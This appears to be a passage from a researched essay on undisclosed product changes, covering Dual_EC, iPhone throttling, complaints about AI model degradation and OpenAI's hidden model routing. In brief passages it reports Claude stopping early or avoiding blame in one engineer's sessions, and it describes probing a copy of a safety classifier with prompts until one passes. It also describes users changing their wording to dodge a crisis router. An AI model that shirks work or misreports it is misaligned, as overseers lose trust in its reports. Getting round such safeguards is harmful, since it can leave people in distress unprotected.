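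Within days of the leak, NIST advised against using Dual_EC and reopened the standard for public comment. In April 2014 it removed the generator from the draft of a revised version. That July, an outside review for NIST's advisory committee led to the recommendation that NIST could ask the NSA for advice but needed enough expertise of its own to judge that advice and reject it. In 2016, after two rounds of public comment, NIST published its process for developing cryptographic standards. The recommendation mattered because, according to *Dual EC* (2015), a detailed history of the affair, the NSA had controlled the standard's path through NIST and the American standards body ANSI.

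The affair also seems to have harmed the NSA's later proposals. Reuters reported in 2017 that delegates from several allied countries were opposing the agency's attempt to make two new ciphers, Simon and Speck, international standards, and that some cited Dual_EC. Nobody had publicly shown that either cipher contained a back door. This fits the prediction that people believe a second suspicion more easily after the first turns out to be true, although Snowden's many other revelations could also have made the delegates wary.

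### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers had a rule against secret designs long before DES. In 1883 the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the system. Under the modern version, Kerckhoffs's principle, only the key should have to be secret. A user can replace a stolen key in seconds, while a new design may take years. Publishing the design also lets outsiders find its flaws.

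DES and Dual_EC both followed the principle in a narrow sense, since anyone could read how they worked. DES did not rely on secret design rules for its security, but outsiders needed those rules to judge its tables. With Dual_EC, the unknown number e could act as a second key that users didn't know existed. Publishing a design is not enough if nobody explains where its constants come from. Many cryptographers now take constants from sources they could not have manipulated, such as the digits of pi.

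The principle applies less well to AI classifiers, which have no key. Their protection depends on millions or billions of learned parameters, and nobody can list in advance the mistakes they will make. An attacker with a copy of the classifier could privately test prompts on it until one got through. The provider could not fix this by changing a key and would probably have to retrain the classifier. Even a classifier that thousands of experts have examined will also produce some false positives, whereas a good cipher protects messages equally well whatever their content.

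A provider therefore has a better reason to hide a classifier's parameters than NIST had to leave Q unexplained. That reason doesn't justify hiding that the classifier exists or that it has just blocked someone. Kerckhoffs's advice is still a useful caution, because attackers can learn a lot about a secret classifier by sending it requests.

### Apple's slowed iPhones

In the encryption cases, experts studied published designs, but iPhone owners could only observe how their phones behaved, which is closer to the position of someone using an AI model. Many owners had believed for years that Apple slowed down old phones to sell new ones, a form of planned obsolescence.

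Late in 2016, some iPhones began shutting down while the battery still had plenty of charge. A worn battery can't always deliver the power a processor needs at full speed. Apple's iOS 10.2.1 update, released in January 2017, addressed this by limiting the processor's speed when necessary. According to the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *In re Apple Inc. Device Performance Litigation* (2022), Apple told users only that the update brought "improvements" and fixed "bugs." Apple did say publicly that shutdowns had fallen by 70 to 80 percent, as 9to5Mac's *Geekbench developer links iPhone performance issues to battery age and iOS updates* recalled, but it didn't say that it had achieved this by making some phones slower.

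Experts missed the change at first. In October 2017 Futuremark, a company that makes benchmarks, examined its own records and concluded that Apple was not deliberately slowing older models. It had looked at average scores, which can hide a problem that affects only phones with worn batteries. John Poole founded the company that makes another benchmark, Geekbench. In *iPhone Performances and their Batteries*, a presentation to Canada's parliament, Poole (2018) said that users had complained in September 2017 of slow iPhones, but that his company at first could find no obvious cause and couldn't reproduce the problem.

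In December, a Reddit user found that replacing an old battery made the phone fast again. Poole then plotted the distribution of about 120,000 user-uploaded scores from the iPhone 6s and iPhone 7 under each version of iOS, and Geekbench (2017) published the charts. Under iOS 10.2.0, the iPhone 6s scores formed one peak around the average. Under 10.2.1, four smaller peaks also appeared at lower scores, and under 11.2.0 the pattern was even stronger. The iPhone 7 showed no such change until 11.2.0.

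Batteries wear out gradually, so wear alone could not explain a sudden change between two versions of iOS. The separate peaks in the charts also suggested that the software was holding some phones at a few fixed speeds. The people who uploaded results had chosen to test their phones, perhaps because the phones were slow, so the charts can't show how many iPhones Apple had slowed. But this bias would not easily produce the same pattern at a different update for each model. The developer Guilherme Rambo soon identified the part of iOS that controlled the speed.

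Poole was also right about Apple's motive, which he believed was to prevent shutdowns, but he criticized the company for not telling users. He wrote that people with a slow phone would think they needed a new phone when they needed only a new battery, and that this would "feed into the 'planned obsolescence' narrative."

Apple confirmed the slowdown on December 20 (Gray, 2017, *Yes, Apple Is Slowing Down Your Old iPhone. Here's Why*), about eleven months after the first update but only two days after Poole's post. It apologized on December 28 in a letter that iClarified reprinted in full in *Apple Posts Open Letter to Customers on iPhone Slowdown* (2017). Apple wrote that it had never done anything to shorten a product's life or push customers into upgrading. It also said it had at first attributed that fall's complaints to minor bugs and the normal effects of installing a new system.

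The admission was true, but many people took it to confirm more than it did. Fortune (2017) called the older belief about forced upgrades a conspiracy theory and described Apple's answer as, in effect, yes, but it's complicated. One reader commenting on iClarified's article claimed to have seen a slowdown at every launch since the iPhone 3G. Another reported that an iPhone 5s took 67 seconds to start with newer software, while one with older software took 45. The iPhone 5s was not on Apple's list of affected models, which began with the iPhone 6. New software often runs more slowly on old hardware, so the second reader may have measured a real slowdown and blamed the wrong cause. A few comments prove little about iPhone owners in general, but they show how confirming one secret can make an older, broader story look proven.

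Besides explaining the slowdown, Apple cut the price of a replacement battery from $79 to $29 through December 2018. In March 2018 it added a setting that shows the battery's condition and lets users turn the slowdown off, so people could check for themselves whether the battery was causing it. When US Senator John Thune questioned the company, it also said it was exploring refunds for people who had already paid full price, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Thune Statement on Apple iPhone 6 Battery Replacement Credit*.

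The legal consequences took much longer:

| Case | Agreed | Sum | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| French consumer authority | February 2020 | €25 million | Apple did not tell users that updates could slow their phones |
| US class action | February 2020 | $310 million to $500 million | Apple secretly slowed phones |
| California, 33 other states and several district attorneys | November 2020 | $113 million | Apple misled users about batteries and updates |

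None of these cases established planned obsolescence. DW's *Apple fined €25 million for slowing iPhone software* (2020) reports that the French inquiry began with a complaint from a group called Halt Planned Obsolescence, but that the authority faulted Apple for failing to inform people. The American judge dismissed the claims about defective batteries but let those about the updates proceed. Fortune (2020) noted that Apple admitted no wrongdoing in its settlement with the states.

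That settlement did force Apple to disclose more in the future. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Becerra Announces $113 Million Multistate Settlement Against Apple* (2020) lists the terms. Apple had to keep a prominent web page about how it manages iPhone performance and notify affected users whenever an update noticeably changed it. It also had to show battery information in the settings and train its staff to answer questions.

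The class action shows how hard it is to compensate people for a hidden change. To be paid, owners had to certify under penalty of perjury that they had experienced a slowdown, even though Apple maintained that many would never have noticed one. The administrator sent out almost 96 million notices and received about 3.3 million claims. The Ninth Circuit found the requirement reasonable because people who noticed no effect had no claim to money. It still sent the settlement back in September 2022 because the judge had applied the wrong legal standard. Bloomberg Law's *Apple $310 Million iPhone Battery Deal Gets Judge's Nod Again* (2023) reported that he approved it again in February 2023. Payments began in January 2024, according to the law firm Keller Rohrback's *Apple Device Performance Litigation*. MacDailyNews' *iPhone owners get $92 payouts from Apple in throttling settlement* (2024)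 reported payments of about $92 per claim, instead of the planned $25, because so few claims were filed.

Customers did change their behavior. Morris (2019) reported a rumor, which Apple did not confirm, that the company had replaced 11 million batteries under the offer. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, named the cheap replacements as one of several reasons for weak iPhone sales. This supports Poole's point that some people had been about to replace a phone that needed only a battery. It doesn't show whether customers trusted Apple less, since a $50 discount would have attracted them anyway, and someone who repairs an iPhone remains an Apple customer.

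Apple's explanation did not end the dispute over what the company had known. The Bahraini newspaper Al Bilad (2026) reported in June that a British court was about to hear allegations that Apple had tried to hide documents about deliberately slowing older phones.

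## Complaints that models were secretly weakened, 2023 to 2026

Poole used about 120,000 benchmark scores to show that Apple was slowing some iPhones. People have made similar complaints about AI models since 2023, usually with far less data. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), users have complained that almost every popular language model "got dumber" after its release. Some suspected providers of weakening the models on purpose to save money.

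### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its best model, in March 2023. By July many regular users were convinced it had become worse, and one widely viewed claim was that OpenAI had degraded it to save computation. OpenAI denied this. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that people who believed the claim took the denial as gaslighting.

That month a study seemed to confirm the suspicion. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, both of which OpenAI still offered to developers. In one test, which asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, the March version answered correctly 97.6 percent of the time and the June version 2.4 percent, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

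But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100 percent and one that always answered no would have scored zero, even if neither could test whether a number was prime. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, which are products of smaller numbers, they found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite." The collapse in accuracy mostly reflected a change in what GPT-4 guessed.

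Chen and colleagues then revised their test to include 500 primes and 500 composites:

| Model | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, an older model | 49.6% | 76.2% |

The June version of GPT-4 called 98.7 percent of the numbers composite, which guarantees a score near 50 percent on a balanced test. Its accuracy had still fallen since March, but by 33 points instead of 95, while GPT-3.5's had risen. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that all the versions were equally bad also looks too harsh, because they had left out composites with a factor below 30. Most of the composites in the revised test were even or had another small factor, and the March version of GPT-4 could recognize at least the multiples of 2 and 5.

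The March version had also followed an instruction that the June version ignored. When Chen and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, the March version wrote 638 characters on average and the June version wrote about four, the length of "[No]". Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6 percent and the June version 51.0 percent, so most of the decline came from the June version skipping the reasoning.

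Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished a model's capability, meaning what it can do, from its behavior, meaning what it does with a particular prompt. They argued that the study showed only a change in behavior. Such a change can still cause problems for a developer whose product depends on the old behavior. In another test, the June version added extra text around its computer code, so the code no longer ran unedited. With the extra text removed, the June version succeeded 70 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for the March version. Zaharia confirmed that he and his colleagues were not accusing OpenAI of weakening GPT-4 on purpose.

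Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, thought users were noticing more flaws because the novelty had worn off. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* supports this explanation with 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024 by people who didn't know which models had written the answers. Voters judged unchanged models more harshly over time, which the study attributes to rising standards. This doesn't rule out a real decline in any particular case. Willison also thought the bigger story might be that OpenAI changed its models without publishing release notes.

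### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

Anthropic rejected similar complaints twice in 2024. The second time, a popular Reddit post said that Claude had been "dumbed down." Alex Albert of Anthropic replied that the company had found no widespread problem and had not changed the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or the software that ran it. The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* quotes a Reddit user who was "sick of being gaslit" and reports that the poster had canceled a subscription. Anthropic also began publishing the system prompts for its chat site.

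In August 2025 the complaints turned out to have a technical cause. Anthropic confirmed that a botched software upgrade had degraded some Opus 4.1 answers for 56.5 hours. Willison (2025) reported this in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* and noted that such complaints often prove unfounded. In *Model output quality* (2025), a notice posted on its status page on September 9, Anthropic disclosed two bugs affecting other models and thanked users for detailed reports that had helped to find them.

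Anthropic published a full postmortem on September 17. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes the three causes. The first was a routing error that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. When the error began on August 5, it affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. After Anthropic changed how it distributed the load, the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour on August 31. Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, so some users got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

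The second bug was a wrong setting on servers that used Google's chips. It corrupted some of the text as the models produced it and caused the 56.5-hour episode. The third was an error in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. For almost two weeks, it disrupted how Claude Haiku 3.5 picked from the most likely next words.

These bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so users could honestly disagree about whether Claude had gotten worse. Anthropic said it never reduced quality because of demand or server load.

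### Claude Code in spring 2026

On April 2, 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chipmaker AMD, wrote on the code-sharing site GitHub that developers could no longer trust Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code with complex engineering. VentureBeat reported that she supported this with an analysis of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, the individual steps in which the model reads a file, edits it or runs a command.

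In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) presented an analysis of one engineer's logs and said that Claude had written it. The model read 6.6 files for every edit until February 12, but only 2.0 after March 8. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2 to 33.7 percent. Its written reasoning, or "thinking," also seemed to have shrunk by about two-thirds by late February. Anthropic hid this text from users in March, so the analysis estimated its later length from a data field that had closely correlated with it before.

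The logs show a large change in one engineer's sessions, but the comparison was flawed. Most of the January logs were missing. The engineer ran one to three sessions at a time in February and more than ten, across several projects, in March. A script for catching Claude when it stopped early or avoided blame triggered 173 times after March 8 and never before. But the engineer had written the script in response to those failures, adding phrases one at a time, so the lack of earlier triggers is weak evidence of a change.

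The analysis also tested a popular theory that Claude thought less at busy times. After March 8, the estimated reasoning was shorter outside working hours, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The analysis still concluded that Anthropic was rationing reasoning based on load.

The complaint drew more than 2,200 reactions and 293 comments on GitHub, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. On April 7 a viral post on X said someone had measured how much "dumber" Claude had become and found a 67 percent drop. In the analysis, that figure was the estimated drop in the length of Claude's reasoning in late February.

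Another widely shared number came from BridgeMind, which runs BridgeBench, a test of how often models make things up. On April 12 it posted that Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3 to 68.3 percent accuracy and from second to tenth place. It called the model "nerfed," gaming slang for deliberately weakened. Okoth reported in *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'* (2026) that BridgeMind also described the drop as a 98 percent increase in hallucinations.

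The two runs were not comparable, because a new set of tasks can lower a score even if the model is the same. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the first run used six tasks and the second used 30. On the six tasks they shared, Claude's score fell only from 87.6 to 85.4 percent. He traced most of the larger swing to a single result that BridgeMind had not repeated.

### Theories and first replies

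Many users thought Anthropic was saving computing power. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* reported that some suspected it was reserving the power for Mythos, a larger model it had announced but not released to the public. The theory was plausible. On March 26 Anthropic had tightened usage limits at peak hours because of growing demand. It estimated that about 7 percent of users would hit limits they would otherwise have avoided. It had also suffered outages, and an internal memo by OpenAI's revenue chief claimed that Anthropic had failed to secure enough computing capacity, though OpenAI, as a rival, had an interest in that claim. None of these facts showed that Anthropic had weakened a model.

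Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, answered Laurenzo on GitHub. He said hiding the reasoning had not reduced it, and pointed to two other changes. Since February 9 the model had adjusted its own amount of reasoning, and in early March Anthropic had lowered the default "effort" setting from high to medium. He denied that the model had been secretly weakened, because the company had announced the new default in its changelog and in a message inside the program.

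Cherny's reply left some complaints unexplained. In *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, Nolan (2026) quoted a research manager at Microsoft who had set the effort level to maximum and still found Claude "extremely sloppy." A lower default could not have caused this. Nolan also reported that some subscribers couldn't change the setting in Anthropic's desktop apps.

### The April 23 postmortem

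Three weeks after Laurenzo's complaint, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the problems to three changes.

Anthropic lowered the default effort level on March 4. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had produced slightly worse results but much shorter waits. The company added notices explaining how to raise the setting, but most users did not change it. Anthropic restored the higher default on April 7 and called the original decision a mistake.

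The second problem was a bug introduced on March 26. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation as a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the program kept deleting it on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less of this record, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. The deletions also kept the system from reusing text it had already processed, which Anthropic believes used up customers' usage limits faster.

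Code reviews and automated tests missed the bug because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder for staff to reproduce. Anthropic fixed it on April 10.

On April 16 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt to make Claude less wordy. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of testing had found no harm, but broader tests later showed a 3 percent drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

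The users were right that Claude Code had become worse, but the evidence did not support the theory that Anthropic had secretly weakened the model to save capacity. The faults were in the software around the models, and developers who used the API directly were unaffected. The postmortem also did not describe any swap to a weaker model, whereas ChatGPT and Codex had switched models without announcing it. The change in default effort comes closest to the accusation, since Anthropic knowingly chose less reasoning, but it told users about the change and gave waiting times as the reason. Less reasoning also saves computation, so outsiders can't rule out that capacity played some part in the decision.

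The three causes don't explain everything in Laurenzo's analysis either. Its weekly figures fell sharply before the first of them:

| Week beginning | Files read per edit | Change that week |
|---|---|---|
| February 2 | 6.3 | |
| February 9 | 5.2 | Model starts deciding how much to reason |
| February 16 | 2.8 | |
| March 2 | 2.5 | Default effort lowered |
| March 23 | 2.0 | Bug starts deleting reasoning |
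| March 30 | 1.6 | |

The February change may have caused part of the early fall, but a change in the engineer's work may have too, and it isn't possible to separate the two effects using the logs.

### Cancellations and distrust

The evidence that users left is anecdotal. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reported that several people said they had canceled their subscriptions, but Anthropic published no count. The reactions on GitHub measure attention, since a person can react without having had the problem. Dave Kennedy, head of the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47 percent drop in Claude's code quality. That figure combined defects, security problems and completion rates, so it is hard to compare with Anthropic's 3 percent.

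Several users said Anthropic had "gaslit" them. Users were complaining about results, but the company had answered a question about its intentions, as Instagram had when it denied shadowbanning. One user welcomed the postmortem but didn't trust that Anthropic had fixed everything.

The capacity theory also persisted. InfoQ (2026) quoted a developer who called latency "a convenient excuse," and others who objected that Anthropic had changed the system prompt without telling users. Anthropic acknowledged in a statement to Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure. On May 7, Orosz (2026) was still asking in *The Pulse* whether a capacity shortage had turned the company against developers.

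Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers and promised to have more employees use the public version of Claude Code. It also said it would test every change to the system prompt on each model and explain product decisions through a new account on X.

### How many tasks a fair comparison needs

Suppose a model used to solve 60 percent of a developer's tasks, and the developer suspects that it now solves only 50 percent. A common statistical standard allows a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. It also requires an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop if it is real, which statisticians call the test's power. The number of tasks needed for each version, n, is about

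n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5 percent limit and 0.84 from the 80 percent power. With the developer's numbers:

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01 ≈ 384

A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so the developer needs roughly 390 tasks on the old version and another 390 on the new one. Detecting smaller drops takes many more tasks, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a fall from 60 to 57 percent would take about 4,200 tasks per version, which helps explain how a company's tests can miss a small decline.

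A few bad afternoons are little evidence that a model was weakened. If a developer gives an unchanged model ten tasks each afternoon and it solves 60 percent on average, it will fail at six or more of them on about one afternoon in six. Among 100,000 such developers, about 460 would have three afternoons that bad in a row by chance. Those developers have the most reason to post about it, and readers don't see everyone else's ordinary afternoons.

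The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent. Ten failures in one project may all come from the same misunderstanding, and in August 2025 a single routing error could degrade a whole conversation. A specific failure that others can reproduce is often more useful than a success rate. Anthropic said that users who posted such examples helped it find the 2026 problems.

Independent trackers test models repeatedly instead of relying on impressions. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes one that runs programming tasks every day. Its creators started it because of Anthropic's 2025 postmortem. At 50 tasks a day, a daily score near 60 percent has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so detecting a ten-point drop would take about eight days of tests before the change and eight after it. Another tracker, AI Stupid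 Level, collects ten days of results before its main detector checks for a sustained decline.

Running the same tasks on both versions makes a comparison more sensitive. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses a test that counts only the tasks that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If quality hasn't changed, about as many of those tasks should go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. With enough tasks, the test can detect a drop of just 0.3 percent. A provider can easily run it before an update, but outsiders often can't because they have lost access to the old version.

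Daily tests have also found changes unrelated to how well a model solved problems. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) repeatedly asked several chatbots the same political questions. On some days Claude Sonnet 5 reported that its training data ended in August 2026 instead of January, and its political answers changed on exactly those days. Claude Opus 5 became markedly more neutral on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Methods such as the one in *You've Changed* (2025) can detect a provider's changes to a model without relying on the provider's word, but they can't identify the reason for the changes.

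## Unannounced model switching in ChatGPT and Codex

In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT and programming tool Codex sometimes answered users with a different model from the one they had chosen. Users could show this without benchmarks or statistics, because technical data in their own sessions included the name of the model that had replied. The data didn't include OpenAI's reason for switching models or the number of people affected.

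### The GPT-5 router

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, by Wu's (2026) calculation in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. In *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, Goldman (2025) described GPT-5 as a network of models, some weaker and cheaper and others stronger and more expensive. Many users assumed it was a single model. A program called a router read each request and picked the model to answer it. Hard questions were supposed to go to a reasoning model, which works on a problem for longer before answering.

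OpenAI had explained this in its launch post and listed the models in the system card. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the router as a solution to the old menu of models, which he called a "very confusing mess." But OpenAI had also removed GPT-4o from the menu, and the router worked badly at first. Within days the company brought GPT-4o back for paying users and said it had fixed the routing.

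Some users suspected that OpenAI was deliberately deceiving them, and a router that can pick a cheaper model gives a provider an obvious way to save money. But the published figures suggest that the router sent free users to expensive models more often. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) reports that free users' use of reasoning models, which are the expensive ones, rose from under 1 percent to 7 percent in four months. The router may still have saved money on easy questions, and the figures don't cover subscribers, who had been used to choosing an expensive model themselves.

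OpenAI stopped this automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan on December 11. In a release note quoted in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*, OpenAI said the change was meant "to maximise choice," since people could still select reasoning manually. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributed it to cost-cutting in its headline. Saving money is therefore a more plausible motive for removing the router than for introducing it, though it may not have been the only one. The router had also reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, apparently because they preferred quick answers.

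### September 2025

On September 2, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced a second use for the router. ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected." The post argued that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate. It didn't mention whether users would see a notice. Reece (2025), a software developer, welcomed the plan that day and regretted only that it hadn't come sooner.

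Two weeks later, on September 16, Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to "treat our adult users like adults," a phrase some of those users soon quoted back at the company.

On September 27, a user on X reported that ChatGPT was passing messages to a model called gpt-5-chat-safety, which OpenAI had never mentioned. The name appeared in the data that ChatGPT's servers send with each answer. Others checked their own sessions and found the same thing. The first report was posted at about 10:24 UTC and OpenAI's public reply at about 20:13, based on the posting times encoded in X's post numbers.

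Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that reply, which Willison (2025) reproduced. Turley confirmed that OpenAI had started testing a safety router. When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics," the system might switch to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for such cases. The router worked message by message, and the switch was temporary. ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

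| | OpenAI's post, September 2 | Turley's reply, September 27 | Users' session data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Some sensitive conversations, such as those showing acute distress | Sensitive and emotional topics | Also friendly remarks and questions about the model's persona |
| Replacement | A reasoning model, such as GPT-5-thinking | A reasoning model or GPT-5 | gpt-5-chat-safety |
| Notice | Not mentioned | ChatGPT answers if asked | Model's name in technical data only |

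OpenAI had justified the plan by citing the strengths of reasoning models, while the name gpt-5-chat-safety suggests that the replacement was an ordinary chat model. The name is weak evidence, but if it was accurate, OpenAI's September 2 argument didn't apply to the model that users were getting.

Asking ChatGPT was also a poor substitute for a notice. People would only think to ask if they already suspected a switch. And because the router assessed each message separately, a neutral question about the active model could go to the user's usual model even if a different model had written the previous answer. Turley's reply didn't address this.

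### Which claims held up

Turley's reply confirmed the central claim that OpenAI was overriding users' choice of model without telling them when it did so. Calling the router "undisclosed" was only partly accurate, since OpenAI had announced the plan, including the override, almost four weeks earlier. But it had not announced that the test had begun, and a reader of the post could reasonably have expected the router to switch models only during a crisis.

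It was harder to establish how easily the router was triggered. The most detailed attempt, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025), examined 48 exchanges with ChatGPT in which the user called the model "Nexus." GPT-5 handled the request "Distil that last reply for me," but the router sent "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" to gpt-5-chat-safety. Lex concluded that the router reacted to "any" emotional or personal message and was policing people's relationships with the model.

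The pair of prompts is good evidence that harmless messages could trigger the router, but not that any emotional message would. All the exchanges came from one user, and the two prompts followed different earlier messages, which may also have affected the routing. The second prompt added both praise and a name, so either could have made the difference. Lex also sorted only the messages that the router had switched. To show that it switched all emotional messages, he would have had to look for ones it didn't switch.

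A router aimed purely at crises would also catch many harmless messages, because crises are rare. In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05 percent of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, or 5 in every 10,000. Suppose a classifier catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the rest:

correct flags = 0.9 × 5 = 4.5

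false flags = 0.01 × 9,995 ≈ 100

About 96 percent of the flagged messages would then be harmless. These error rates are invented because OpenAI hasn't published the real ones, but the company did write that it has to "tolerate some false positives." Such errors could explain much of what users saw. Turley's wording suggests that OpenAI also deliberately targeted more than crises, and outsiders couldn't tell how much of the switching came from errors and how much was intended.

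The Decoder reported that there also seemed to be a second hidden model, gpt-5-a-t-mini, for requests that might involve something illegal. Turley's reply covered only sensitive and emotional topics, so it didn't confirm this.

Lex's legal claims had the least support. He wrote that silent switching could be a deceptive trade practice, for example under Australian consumer law. He may be right, but he inferred illegality from the lack of notice alone, without examining OpenAI's terms of service, what the law requires or what subscribers had been led to expect.

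### Safety and paid choice

OpenAI had a serious reason to intervene. It estimated that in a given week 0.15 percent of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. According to The Decoder, an update in spring 2025 had made GPT-4o so agreeable that it affirmed destructive emotions, and OpenAI withdrew the update. Someone who is suicidal may not be in a good position to pick the safest model. If the router had been optional, some of the people it was meant for would probably have turned it off.

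This argument depends on the replacement being safer. Clinicians who compared answers to difficult conversations for OpenAI found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable ones from its new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. More importantly, the new model they judged was a version from October, after the dispute. In OpenAI's automated tests, the previous GPT-5 behaved as intended in 27 percent of difficult mental health conversations, compared with 92 percent for the new one. Neither result shows how gpt-5-chat-safety performed in September. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), an independent test, found that the smaller GPT-5-mini recognized crises better than GPT-4o but scored lower on the safety of its advice.

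Subscribers had paid for a choice of models and could no longer rely on it. In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching*, Nield quoted one who called the model menu "basically UI theater." Nobody could turn the router off, which Nield compared to watching television with the parental controls locked when there are no children in the house.

Users had complained about losing their choice of model even before the safety router. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protests over GPT-4o's removal in August, quotes one user who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Others had spent a lot of time fitting GPT-4o into their work and said that losing it without warning had hurt their business. Telling users about a switch would not have satisfied those who objected to having their choice overridden.

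Lex also argued that by justifying the router as a response to acute distress, OpenAI implicitly treated every user it switched as a possible crisis case. A notice that named the new model, as Anthropic's later fallback notices did, would tell users what had happened without suggesting a diagnosis.

### What OpenAI and its users did next

OpenAI kept the safety router. In its October post, OpenAI said it had rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and it published the estimates and test results above. The December change applied to switching for difficult questions, and OpenAI did not mention ending the safety routing in the release note. On February 13, 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT with about two weeks' notice, so users who had objected to being switched away from it could no longer use it there at all.

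By then many of them distrusted the company's motives. During the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI had asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. In November an employee who posts as "roon" had called GPT-4o insufficiently aligned and added, "I hope it dies soon." Both incidents made it easier to believe that OpenAI built the router to drive people away from GPT-4o, though neither shows that it did.

Wu collected 61,846 public posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026. The movement organized collective action, and some users moved to other services. These posts can't show how common that was, because Wu searched only for a protest hashtag, which satisfied users had no reason to use. The posts also mix anger about the router with anger about both removals of GPT-4o. Wu uses the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit (unhappy customers leave) and voice (they complain). People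 who had built habits around one model found it hard to leave because no competitor offered it, which may help explain why they complained for so long.

Users could also try to avoid the router by changing how they wrote. Anyone who read Lex's comparison would learn that an impersonal tone might keep them on their chosen model. This is harmless when someone wants a summary, but a person in real distress might learn to hide it, and the safeguard would then miss someone it was built for. The number of people who tried this is unknown.

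### Codex in February 2026

Five months after the ChatGPT dispute, something similar happened to programmers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 5, 2026) described safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, a new model with strong hacking skills. It warned that classifiers looking for suspicious activity might affect developers and security professionals while OpenAI adjusted them. It didn't say that flagged users would get an older model.

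One user found that out a week later. In *Ask HN* (2026), a question on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a Codex subscriber wrote that the tool had suddenly become much slower that afternoon and felt different. The subscriber turned on detailed logging, and the log listed GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered, which is much stronger evidence of a switch than the changes in speed and feel alone.

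OpenAI's *Codex Manual* confirms that classifiers sent traffic they flagged as high-risk to GPT-5.2 because that model was less capable at cybersecurity. OpenAI expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but did not say how many users or requests this included. It acknowledged that the classifiers could flag legitimate security work and work unrelated to security.

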